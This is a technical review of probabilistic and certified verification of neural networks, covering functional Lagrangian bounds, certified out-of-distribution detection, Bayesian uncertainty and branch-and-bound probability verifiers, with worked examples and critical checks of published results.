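On the convolutional networks, bound propagation proves nothing useful because its upper bounds on confidence exceed the confidences of nearly all in-distribution images. The functional Lagrangian obtains a guarantee for every one of these networks, and on VGG-64 it adds only 13% to the running time. But the only guarantees above 50% are for the MLP at the two smaller radii. The VGG results also use a radius of about a quarter of a colour level, so an adversary can change each pixel very little. Most of the gap between 29.5% and a useful guarantee must therefore come from the bounds or from the network itself.

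The times are less reliable than the scores. Berrada and colleagues repeated the VGG-64 runs after replacing the solver in the dropout layer with interval arithmetic, which needs less computation. Yet the median time for computing the activation bounds rose from 372 to 8,550 seconds, and they do not explain why.

The MLP's AAUC rises from 86.9% at radius 0.01 to 88.8% at radius 0.05. With a perfect attack, it could only fall or stay the same, because every perturbation within 0.01 is also within 0.05. Unless the images or random draws differed between runs, the attack at 0.05 must have missed perturbations as harmful as those it found at 0.01, and the true worst-case AUC at 0.05 is at most 86.9% and may be much lower. The wide gap between the AAUC and the GAUC of 36.1% could therefore be due to a weak attack as well as to loose bounds.

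Attacks on OOD images fail easily because, when a network has low confidence on such an image, its output can be constant around it, so the gradient is zero and gradient ascent does not move. Bitterwolf and colleagues started their attacks from several points and also tested each network on images that had worked against other networks. Without this transfer, some networks appeared far more robust than they were. Meinke and colleagues later broke two published defences with better adapted attacks.

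### The printed network sizes

The results table in the 2021 paper lists 3.0, 5.9 and 11.8 million neurons for the three VGG networks. These numbers do not fit the architecture in the appendix. For a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels, and with padding that keeps the edges, VGG-64 has the following activations:

- 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 in the first convolutional layer;
- 16 × 16 × 64 = 16,384 in the second;
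- 8 × 8 × 128 = 8,192 in the third;
- 4 × 4 × 128 = 2,048 in the fourth;
- 128 in the fully connected layer.

The total is 92,288, and the printed 11.8 million is 128 times that. The printed figures for VGG-32 (5.9 million) and VGG-16 (3.0 million) are also 128 times their totals of 46,208 and 23,168, likely because a program counted the activations for a batch of 128 images. The printed parameter counts, from 83,000 to 0.5 million, do fit the architecture.

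VGG-64 has about 92,000 activations, which was large for a verifier in 2021 and is somewhat larger than the models of over 65,000 neurons in the later work on SDP-CROWN. But only 128 of its units are random. They drop out independently, and all the layers before them are deterministic.

### Noise from an uncertain family

The third detection experiment uses random noise and a deterministic network, a convolutional MNIST classifier. The reported count of 9,972 activations does match the network's architecture. Berrada and colleagues trained it with CEDA, which penalises high confidence on a set of unrelated images without computing bounds. The noise family is the one described earlier, with a range of ±0.04 on each pixel, σ = 0.1 and independence across pixels.

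| Method | Properties of the noise it uses, according to the paper | GAUC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | Range | 5.4% | 227.7 |
| Linear multipliers | Range and mean | 5.6% | 661.8 more |
| Exponential term in the first multiplier | Range, mean, tails and independence | 23.2% | 760.7 more |

Berrada and colleagues attribute the gain to the use of the noise distribution instead of its range alone. The tail condition cannot be the reason, because Hoeffding's lemma already guarantees it for zero-mean noise in this range. The lemma has a short proof. Let ε be 0.04. Between −ε and ε, the curve exp(tω) lies on or below the straight line through its endpoints:

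exp(tω) ≤ [(ε + ω) exp(tε) + (ε − ω) exp(−tε)] / (2ε).

If ω has mean zero, the right-hand side averages to half of exp(tε) + exp(−tε). The power series of this expression is 1 + (tε)²/2 + (tε)⁴/24 + …, and no term in it exceeds the corresponding term of exp(ε²t²/2), which is 1 + (tε)²/2 + (tε)⁴/8 + …. Hence

E[exp(tω)] ≤ exp(ε²t²/2) for every t.

Because ε is well below the permitted σ of 0.1, the noise family differs from an adversary's choices only in that the noise must have zero mean and be independent between pixels.

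Either can make a large difference. Suppose the probability of some label is 1/(1 + exp(−t)), where t = −4 + 0.2s and s is the sum of the noise on 784 pixels. Without noise, the probability is 0.018.

| Noise within ±0.04 on each pixel | Highest expected probability of the label |
|---|---|
| Chosen by an adversary | 0.91 |
| Zero mean, possibly correlated | 0.45 |
| Zero mean and independent | Below 0.02 |

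The worst correlated noise raises all pixels by 0.04 half the time and lowers them by 0.04 the other half. Linear multipliers cannot prove a bound below 0.45 here, because their averages are the same for this noise as for independent noise. The multiplier exp(t) uses independence and proves a bound of 0.019.

However, the reported gain probably comes from the noise having zero mean, not from its independence. The published procedure cannot improve on the best linear multipliers because of its tangent-line step, and their bound needs only a zero mean at each pixel. If the runs followed this procedure and the final layer's maxima were correct, the 23.2% also holds for correlated noise, such as a flicker that brightens or darkens the whole image with equal probability. The linear runs may have ignored the mean, since their result of 5.6% is barely above the 5.4% from the range alone.

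If the runs instead solved the second layer more tightly than the paper describes, the certificate may hold only when the noise is independent. Longer runs with linear multipliers and an input problem that uses the zero mean could settle this. A result near 23.2% would cover correlated noise without further assumptions.

### Networks trained for certified detection

Certified detection is easier if the network is trained for it. Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD, trains on the familiar images together with a large set of outliers. The training objective includes the penalty log(m²/2 + 1), where m is the largest interval bound on an outlier's logit differences. The logarithm is needed because m can start out several orders of magnitude larger than the ordinary training loss. When m reaches zero, all logits are provably equal everywhere within the radius, so the confidence with ten classes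 is 10%.

Penalising every outlier this way also makes the network less confident on familiar CIFAR-10 images, because some training outliers show objects from the same ten classes. The variant GOOD-80 applies the worst-case penalty only to the 80% of outliers with the lowest bounds, and a penalty without perturbations to the rest.

Meinke and colleagues separated the two tasks. Their system, ProoD, combines an ordinary classifier with a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability q(x) that image x is familiar. If the classifier assigns label y the probability c(y | x) and there are K labels, the combined prediction is

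p(y | x) = q(x) c(y | x) + (1 − q(x))/K.

Since c(y | x) is at most 1, the confidence cannot exceed 1/K + q(x)(K − 1)/K, whatever the classifier outputs. If interval arithmetic proves that q stays below 0.2 within the radius, the confidence with ten labels stays below 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. Only the discriminator, which has a single output, needs to be verified, whereas GOOD has to bound the differences between all pairs of logits.

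The following results are for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.01, ten times the radius in the VGG experiments.

| Network | Classification accuracy | AUC on unaltered images | GAUC | AAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 2020 | 90.1% | 84.3% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| GOOD-100, worst-case penalty on all outliers | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.2% | 54.7% |
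| ProoD | 95.0% | 89.8% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 62.9% | 57.1% | 57.8% |

GOOD-80, GOOD-100 and ProoD all have a higher GAUC than VGG-64, which has 29.5%, even though their perturbations are ten times as large. Meinke and colleagues also judge the guarantees from such training to be significantly better than those of Berrada and colleagues. They refer to networks trained with ACET, which uses attacks on outliers during training, but the conference version of the 2021 paper reports no ACET network, so the comparison may concern the earlier version.

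ProoD's GAUC is within a percentage point of its AAUC here, so tighter verification with the functional Lagrangian could hardly raise the GAUC of networks like this one. The remaining loss comes from the detector itself, which has to balance guarantees against ordinary performance. The discriminator alone has a GAUC of 57.1% but is poor at recognising unaltered OOD images. ProoD adds a constant of 3 to the discriminator's logit, which multiplies the odds that an image is familiar by about 20. This lets the classifier decide more often but weakens the guarantee.

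The guarantees also vary widely with the images. GOOD-100's GAUC is 97.3% for photographs of house numbers against CIFAR-100 at a radius of 0.03. For MNIST digits against EMNIST letters at a radius of 0.3, its GAUC is only 3.3%, although its AUC on the unaltered letters is 99.0%. ProoD's GAUC falls to 17.3% with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. It is 57.5% for a nine-class set of much higher-resolution animal photographs against flowers.

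This training requires suitable outliers, which the Bayesian and dropout experiments did not use. The discriminator can still be added to a network that already exists, which is the case Berrada and colleagues designed their method for. Meinke and colleagues also attached it to a finished classifier without retraining that classifier, which had learned from outliers but not from proven bounds. The combination kept the classifier's accuracy and had a GAUC of 44.7% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The same formula would work with a Bayesian or dropout classifier, because an averaged softmax probability is also at most 1. An owner who is free to add a component can therefore get a stronger guarantee this way than by verifying the classifier. Verifying the original network is still necessary when the system cannot be changed, or when an outside assessor wants to know what the network itself will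 do.

A more recent paper, *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), certifies a limit on false alarms (familiar inputs flagged as OOD) for detectors that keep learning from the inputs they flag. In a stress test, an adversary moved OOD inputs towards their nearest familiar neighbours in the detector's feature space. The average rate of false alarms fell slightly, from 5.8% to 4.5%, but the share of OOD inputs that the detector caught fell from 61.5% to 0.4%. A certificate on false alarms thus gives no protection against the missed detections that a GAUC measures. Other research, such as *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), uses smoothing, which combines a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input.

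### Does Bayesian uncertainty reveal unfamiliar inputs?

A proven upper bound on the network's confidence is useful only if that confidence differs between familiar and unfamiliar images. The usual argument for Bayesian networks is that networks sampled from the posterior agree where there were training data and disagree elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, dispute that Bayesian inference has this effect in general.

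Uncertainty can vanish even at inputs far from all the data. In a simple example, the prior allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. A few observations are enough to identify g as the correct one, which removes all uncertainty about the function. Whether uncertainty stays high away from the data therefore depends on which functions the prior allows, and so on the network's architecture and the prior distribution of its weights.

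To study this without the errors of an approximate posterior, D'Angelo and Henning use a limiting case. As its layers become infinitely wide, a Bayesian network with a suitable prior turns into a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose posterior has an exact formula for regression. The posterior variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) k(x, xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are the training inputs, the weights βᵢ(x) depend on the data and on x, and the kernel k measures how strongly the prior ties two outputs together. With the common RBF kernel, k(x, x) is constant and k(x, xᵢ) shrinks with the distance between the inputs. The sum then resembles an estimate of how densely the training data lie around x, so the uncertainty is high wherever data are scarce.

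For a ReLU network's kernel, k(x, x) varies from input to input, and the kernel's values do not track the distance between inputs. On a two-dimensional test problem, the uncertainty from this kernel followed the data less well than the uncertainty from the RBF kernel, and finite-width networks behaved like infinite-width ones. Networks with cosine activations came close to the RBF behaviour. All the networks verified in the 2021 experiments use ReLU.

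In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, D'Angelo and Henning also found an image of clothing on which an infinitely wide ReLU network was much less uncertain than on a familiar digit. They had picked the least uncertain OOD image and the most uncertain familiar one, so this shows that the ranking can fail but not how often. They also make a broader point about generalisation, that knowledge which improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. For data with a periodic pattern, a prior restricted to periodic functions halved the test error compared with an RBF prior, from 0.029 to 0.014. But it also removed the high uncertainty outside the range of the data, because such a prior extends the pattern everywhere.

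These results concern disagreement between draws, whereas the certificates bound averaged confidence. An averaged confidence of 50% can come from draws that disagree or from draws that all split their probability equally between two labels, and a confidence threshold treats the two cases alike. D'Angelo and Henning prefer disagreement because low confidence may only mean that a familiar image is ambiguous. Averaged softmax confidence can therefore be a workable signal even where disagreement is a poor one. Softmax confidence is often workable for deterministic networks too. For example, the ordinary MNIST classifier that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained had an AUC of 88.0% on unaltered EMNIST letters.

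Some theoretical results also favour Bayesian networks. ReLU networks become ever more confident in almost every direction away from the training data, and Meinke and colleagues cite proofs by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig that this effect is limited in Bayesian networks. However, those guarantees apply in the limit of large distances, and neither letters nor CIFAR-100 photographs are that far from the training images.

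The 2021 experiments cannot settle the question, because they do not compare against a deterministic network with the same architecture and training. Their certificates also do not use disagreement between draws. Linear multipliers cannot prove a bound below the mean network's score, so every upper bound proven for a Bayesian or dropout network in these experiments also holds for the corresponding mean network, which has no randomness.

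## Verifiers that bound a probability by dividing the space

A functional Lagrangian certificate bounds an average, such as a network's expected confidence. Many safety requirements instead limit how often something happens, such as sensor noise leading a controller to a wrong command. The main alternative way to guarantee such limits, which uses no multipliers, is to divide the space of inputs or weights into regions, try to prove each region entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and add up the probabilities of each kind.

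Suppose an input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and a network with a single ReLU unit outputs max(0, 2x − 1). An output is safe if it is at most 0.6. This holds for x up to 0.8, so the true probability of a safe output is 0.8. A verifier can approach this probability by cutting the range of x into equal pieces and bounding the output on each.

| Equal pieces | Proven safe | Proven unsafe | Undecided | Bounds on the probability |
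|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | none | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.75 | none | 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |
| 8 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.75 to 0.875 |

The lower bound is the total probability of the safe pieces, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the undecided region, which always contains the point 0.8. A verifier that splits only undecided pieces therefore halves the gap with each split.

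With more inputs, the boundary between safe and unsafe is a surface with many regions along it. Suppose d inputs each range from 0 to 1, the verifier cuts each range into 100 intervals, and the boundary runs diagonally, so it crosses every column of boxes. At least 100^(d−1) boxes then remain undecided, which is 100 for two inputs, 100 million for five and 10¹⁶ for nine. Splitting only undecided boxes saves work away from the boundary, but the verifier must still split the boxes along it.

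### Branch and bound over the inputs

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe a general verifier of this kind, called PV, which they first released in 2024. It handles networks with fixed weights and random inputs, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose the undecided boxes with the highest probability.
2. Bound the output on each of them with CROWN, a bound propagation method that carries linear functions of the input through the network.
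3. Add the probability of the safe boxes to the lower bound, and subtract that of the unsafe boxes from the upper bound.
4. Cut each remaining box in two along one input.

To choose the input in step 4, PV tries every possible cut with interval arithmetic and takes the most promising one. If an input has no upper limit, the cuts fall at 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and the unbounded remainder becomes less probable with each cut. The probability of a box must have a closed form under the input distribution. It does for many standard distributions, including Bayesian networks over categories such as sex or education. It does not for a Gaussian with correlated inputs, but adding a linear layer to the front of the network allows the Gaussian to be replaced by one with independent inputs.

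PV can also check requirements that combine several probabilities. Demographic parity, a fairness requirement, sets a minimum, often 0.8, for the ratio of a disadvantaged group's chance of a favourable decision to an advantaged group's chance. If the first chance lies between 0.30 and 0.34 and the second between 0.35 and 0.37, the ratio is at least 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81. This is above 0.8, so PV has proven the requirement and can stop refining.

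PV is sound as long as the bounds in step 2 are valid, although Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors in the probabilities. They also prove it complete, provided that the requirement does not hold with exact equality and the output has zero probability of lying exactly on the boundary. In the example with one ReLU unit, 64 equal pieces are enough to prove that the output is safe with probability at least 0.79. No number of halvings can prove "at least 0.8", because the lower bound approaches 0.8 without reaching it. The proof of completeness also requires a cutting rule that eventually reaches every input. The rule used in the experiments does not guarantee this, but a variant that does performed about as well.

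Of the tested networks with a public benchmark history, the largest come from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for crewless aircraft. They have five inputs and six layers of 50 units. The next table shows PV's bounds on how often three of these networks violate a safety property when inputs are drawn uniformly. The exact rates come from ProVe_SLR, an older verifier that ran on stronger hardware.

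| Network | Exact rate | Time for the exact rate | PV's bounds after 10 seconds | PV's bounds after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min | 0.17–2.92% | 1.12–1.75% |
| 4,9 | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min | 0.00–3.31% | 0.08–0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min | 0.90–4.13% | 1.97–2.57% |

In another ACAS Xu test, only two of the five inputs varied, and PV averaged 21 seconds per problem, compared with a published 33 minutes for SpaceScanner, an earlier tool. PV ran on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

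Boetius and colleagues also built a fairness benchmark from US census data to find PV's limits. With a network of ten hidden units, PV needed less than 30 minutes for up to seven inputs, but did not finish within an hour for eight. Network size mattered much less, and with four inputs the running time hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 hidden units. Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate and may not have had a more complicated decision boundary.

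### Splitting on hidden units

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) divides the problem by the behaviour of hidden units, because an image has hundreds or thousands of input dimensions, far too many to split one by one. Each split separates the inputs that make a chosen unit's pre-ReLU value negative from those that don't. The unit's ReLU is linear on each side, so the verifier no longer has to relax it.

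In the example, the value before the ReLU is a = 2x − 1. Without any split, the ReLU lies below the straight line (a + 1)/2, which equals x. The output is therefore at most x and certainly safe for x up to 0.6, which gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the probability. PROVEN, the 2018 method of Weng and colleagues, stops at a bound of this kind. BaB-prob goes on to split the unit:

- If a is negative, the output is 0 and always safe. This branch has probability 0.5.
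- Otherwise the output is exactly 2x − 1, which is safe for x between 0.5 and 0.8. This adds 0.3.

One split gives the exact answer of 0.8, which repeatedly halving the input range never reaches. In a larger network, each branch is a list of such conditions on hidden units. Linear bound propagation replaces every condition and the safety requirement with linear inequalities in the input. The probability that they all hold is a bound for the branch. Once no undecided units remain, the bounds are exact, so the method is sound and complete for ReLU networks. However, n undecided units can produce up to 2ⁿ branches.

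Computing the probabilities then becomes the hard part. Boetius and colleagues had called hidden-unit splits promising, but warned that the resulting regions are not boxes and that integrating over them takes a lot of computation. In their experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities from random samples. The verdicts therefore hold only with a stated confidence, which exceeded 99.99% for nearly all problems, and the soundness proof does not fully apply to them.

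The experiments tested whether a classifier keeps its label with probability at least 0.95 under Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems each method decided within 120 seconds on an RTX 4090 GPU. BaB-prob's results are for the better of its two splitting rules.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Text classification | 30 | 35.3% | 41.5% | 99.8% |
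| MNIST, two layers of 256 units | 784 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% |
| MNIST, ten layers of 1,024 units | 784 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-10, four-layer convolutional | 3,072 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, several architectures | 3,072 | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |

Dividing the input space works better than splitting hidden units when there are five inputs, but worse when there are 30 or more. For a fixed network and a single noise distribution, however, a statistical guarantee does not require a verifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, if at least 96% of about 46,000 runs on random noise keep the label, the probability of keeping it is at least 0.95, with 99.99% confidence. The number of runs needed does not depend on the size of the network or the image. BaB-prob would offer something that sampling cannot if it computed its branch probabilities with guaranteed error limits.

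### Boxes that follow the boundary

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to boxes of inputs but choose the cuts more carefully. Their method, which is for Gaussian inputs, takes the most probable undecided box, runs the network on random points in it, and keeps mainly the points whose outputs lie close to the safety boundary. It then fits these points with a regression tree, a model that predicts a number by comparing inputs with a series of thresholds. The leaves of the tree are smaller boxes whose edges tend to follow the boundary, and CROWN checks each one. Li and colleagues call the boxes probabilistic hulls.

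The random points affect only where the cuts fall. A box counts as safe or unsafe only if CROWN proves that it is, and its probability under a Gaussian can be computed exactly, so the bounds hold with certainty. The search covers a finite region with more than 99.999% of the probability. Leaving the rest out of both sums slightly widens the bounds but keeps them valid.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the gap between the bounds was 0.015 to 0.076 after 47 to 386 seconds on a GPU. ProbStar, a 2023 tool that works only for ReLU networks, left gaps of 0.046 to 0.120 after 145 to 747 seconds on CPUs. A basic branch-and-bound method that always halves the longest side did not finish within two hours. That method is simpler than PV, which picks its cuts with a heuristic, so its failure to finish does not show that regression trees beat PV. Li and colleagues also chose their settings from 250 combinations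 using one of the nine networks, which had the smallest gap.

Their hardest test is a controller for landing a rocket, with nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. The gaps were between 0.08 and 0.65, compared with 0.36 to 0.83 for ProbStar. A gap of 0.65 leaves the probability largely undetermined. The termination proof shows that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen limit. The experiments, however, stopped when no single undecided box exceeded the limit, and many small boxes can add up to a large gap. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still explode with the number of inputs.

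### Safe boxes of weights

For Bayesian networks, the regions can be sets of weights. Wicker and colleagues' 2020 method draws weight vectors from the posterior and puts a box around each one, extending a fixed number of standard deviations in each direction. Bound propagation then checks whether every network in a box gives a safe output on every permitted input. The combined probability of the boxes that pass is a lower bound on probabilistic safety, the probability that one draw of the weights is safe on all permitted inputs.

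A box must be large enough to contain a useful amount of probability but small enough to pass the check. With 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, a box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean has a probability of 6 × 10⁻²¹, compared with 0.07 at three and 0.94 at four. The best size differs from image to image.

Batten and colleagues therefore start with a small box and enlarge it step by step until the check fails, a method they call pure iterative expansion (PIE). A second version, gradient-guided iterative expansion (GIE), also computes how the safety margin changes with each weight. It extends the box further upwards for weights whose increase raises the margin, further downwards for weights whose increase lowers it, and further both ways for weights with no local effect.

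If PIE and the fixed-box method draw the same weights and start from the same size, PIE never gives a worse bound, because its first box is the fixed box. Batten and colleagues claim the same for GIE, but the proof does not apply to GIE. Its first box is larger than the fixed box, so it can fail the check where the fixed box passes.

The table shows the average proven probability of safety, with the same number of bound propagation runs per image for all three methods.

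| Network | Largest pixel change | Fixed boxes | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 × 128 units | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| MNIST, 1 × 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| MNIST, 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MNIST, 2 × 50, wider posterior | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0 | 22.0% | 27.1% | 35.6% |

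The abstract describes the bounds as up to 40% tighter on MNIST and CIFAR-10. That figure does not match the gain for any network in the results, whether measured in percentage points or relative to the older bound. The largest difference is 32.4 points, for the network with 128 units, and the largest ratio between the bounds is almost four, for the network with 512. The CIFAR-10 result is for an unchanged image and a network in which only the last three layers have random weights. Batten and colleagues found and corrected an error in the published code for fixed boxes before the comparison, because it affected the computed probability.

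They report that the six MNIST networks taken from Wicker and colleagues have very narrow posteriors, with standard deviations of about 0.00001, compared with about 0.001 for the wider posterior in the table. Berrada and colleagues' classification tests used six networks from the same source, with the same sizes and radii. If these are the same networks, the 2021 gains in certified accuracy come from nearly deterministic networks and give little evidence of how the functional Lagrangian performs when weights are widely spread.

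### Estimates from sampled weights

A verifier can avoid boxes of weights by checking one sampled network at a time, as Cardelli and colleagues do. To estimate the true probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of a larger error, the Chernoff bound requires n draws, where

n > log(2/γ) / (2θ²).

The number of draws the formula requires does not depend on the number of weights. They tested a convolutional network with over four million weights, which would be far too many for boxes to cover much of the posterior. With θ and γ both at 0.075, the formula requires 292 draws. Their tighter bound lowers this to at most 181 when the evidence indicates that the probability is within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Their experiments took 120 seconds per image on average.

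Any finite number of draws may miss the unsafe weights. If 1% of the posterior is unsafe, 100 draws are all safe with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and 459 draws are all safe about 1% of the time. The confidence level describes how often the procedure goes wrong over many uses, so at γ = 0.075, a test on 500 images could produce about 37 estimates with an error larger than θ. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% only quadruples the number of draws, while making θ ten times smaller multiplies it by a hundred.

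The check on each sampled network also has to be a proof. Cardelli and colleagues used a formal verifier only for small patches of MNIST images, because it did not scale further. On whole images they used attacks, so their result is only an estimate of how often those attacks succeed, and a stronger attack could find more failures.

When a network has few inputs, a guaranteed bound can be tighter than a statistical one. For the first ACAS Xu network in the earlier table, PV proved an upper bound of 2.92% in 10 seconds. The sampling method ε-ProVe took 65 seconds to reach 3.61%, with 99.9% confidence. PV produced a tighter bound in less time in 13 of 36 such comparisons.

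### One distribution or a family

The routes differ in what they allow to vary and in what makes them slow or loose.

| Route | Inputs | Weights | Quantity bounded | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of inputs | One known distribution | Fixed | Probability | Boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs |
| Splits on hidden units | One known distribution | Fixed | Probability | Branches can grow exponentially with the number of undecided units |
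| Boxes of weights | Any input in a set | Random | Probability | A box's probability shrinks exponentially with the number of weights |
| Sampled weights | Any input in a set | Random | Probability, with stated confidence | Draws do not increase, but each check takes longer |
| Functional Lagrangian | Any distribution in a family | Fixed or random | Expected value | One problem per layer, but bounds loosen with width and depth |

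These verifiers can also bound an expected value. For an upper bound, a verifier can multiply each region's probability by the highest value the score takes there and add the results, as BNN-DP does with regions of activations. In the example with one ReLU unit, the average output is 0.25, and four equal regions give bounds of 0.125 and 0.375. Bounding an expected value takes more regions than bounding a probability, because every region where the output varies widens the gap between the bounds, including regions far from the safety boundary.

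A safe box stays safe under any distribution, but its probability changes, so covering a family of distributions also requires finding the member that gives the safe boxes the least probability. Suppose x can follow any distribution on [0, 1] with mean 0.5. The four-piece division proves that x up to 0.75 is safe. One such distribution can put nearly two thirds of its probability just above 0.75 and the rest at 0, so the guaranteed probability of safety falls from 0.75 to one third. Finding the worst member is a linear optimisation over distributions, and none of the three input-space verifiers includes it.

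### A probability inside the functional dual

The functional Lagrangian can bound the probability of an unsafe output if the penalty is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones. The theorem on exact multipliers covers this case because that probability is the penalty's expected value.

In the example, the penalty c is 1 when the output exceeds 0.6, which happens when a = 2x − 1 exceeds 0.6. The best linear multiplier is λ(a) = 0.625(a + 1). Since a averages 0, the input problem gives 0.625. The output problem is to maximise c − λ(a) for a between −1 and 1. This difference is 0 at a = −1, approaches 0 as a falls towards 0.6 from above, and is negative elsewhere, so the maximum is 0. The probability of an unsafe output is therefore at most 0.625, and the probability of a safe output is at least 0.375.

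For a uniform input, this bound is much worse than the 0.75 from four pieces. But the calculation uses only the mean and range of x, so it holds for every distribution between 0 and 1 with mean 0.5. No better bound holds for all of them, because x can be just above 0.8 with probability almost 0.625 and 0 otherwise.

A division into regions corresponds to another multiplier. Let λ be 0 where the verifier has proven safety (x up to 0.75) and 1 elsewhere. The penalty then never exceeds λ, so the output problem contributes nothing, and the average of λ under the uniform distribution is 0.25, the same result as with four pieces. In a deeper network, a step function of the input leaves the whole network inside one layer problem, which the verifier must bound box by box. The exponential growth then comes from the number of steps the multiplier needs.

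The 2021 experiments all bounded an averaged softmax, so they do not show that indicator penalties work well in practice. The search at the final layer used gradient ascent, which relied on the softmax changing gradually with the logits. An indicator's gradient is zero on both sides of its jump, so gradient ascent would have no direction to follow. The exact enumeration of cases also assumes a softmax. For a linear safety limit, a replacement is not hard to write, because the objective can be maximised separately over the safe and unsafe sides.

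The looseness of linear multipliers is the larger obstacle. A detector can still rank images correctly when its confidence bounds are loose, but a safety requirement may limit failures to one in a thousand or fewer, which takes a tight bound to verify. In the earlier example with a sum of 100 random weights, the best linear bound on a probability of about 0.0000003 was 0.67, and the tangent-line procedure from 2021 would lose all the improvement that an exponential multiplier provides.
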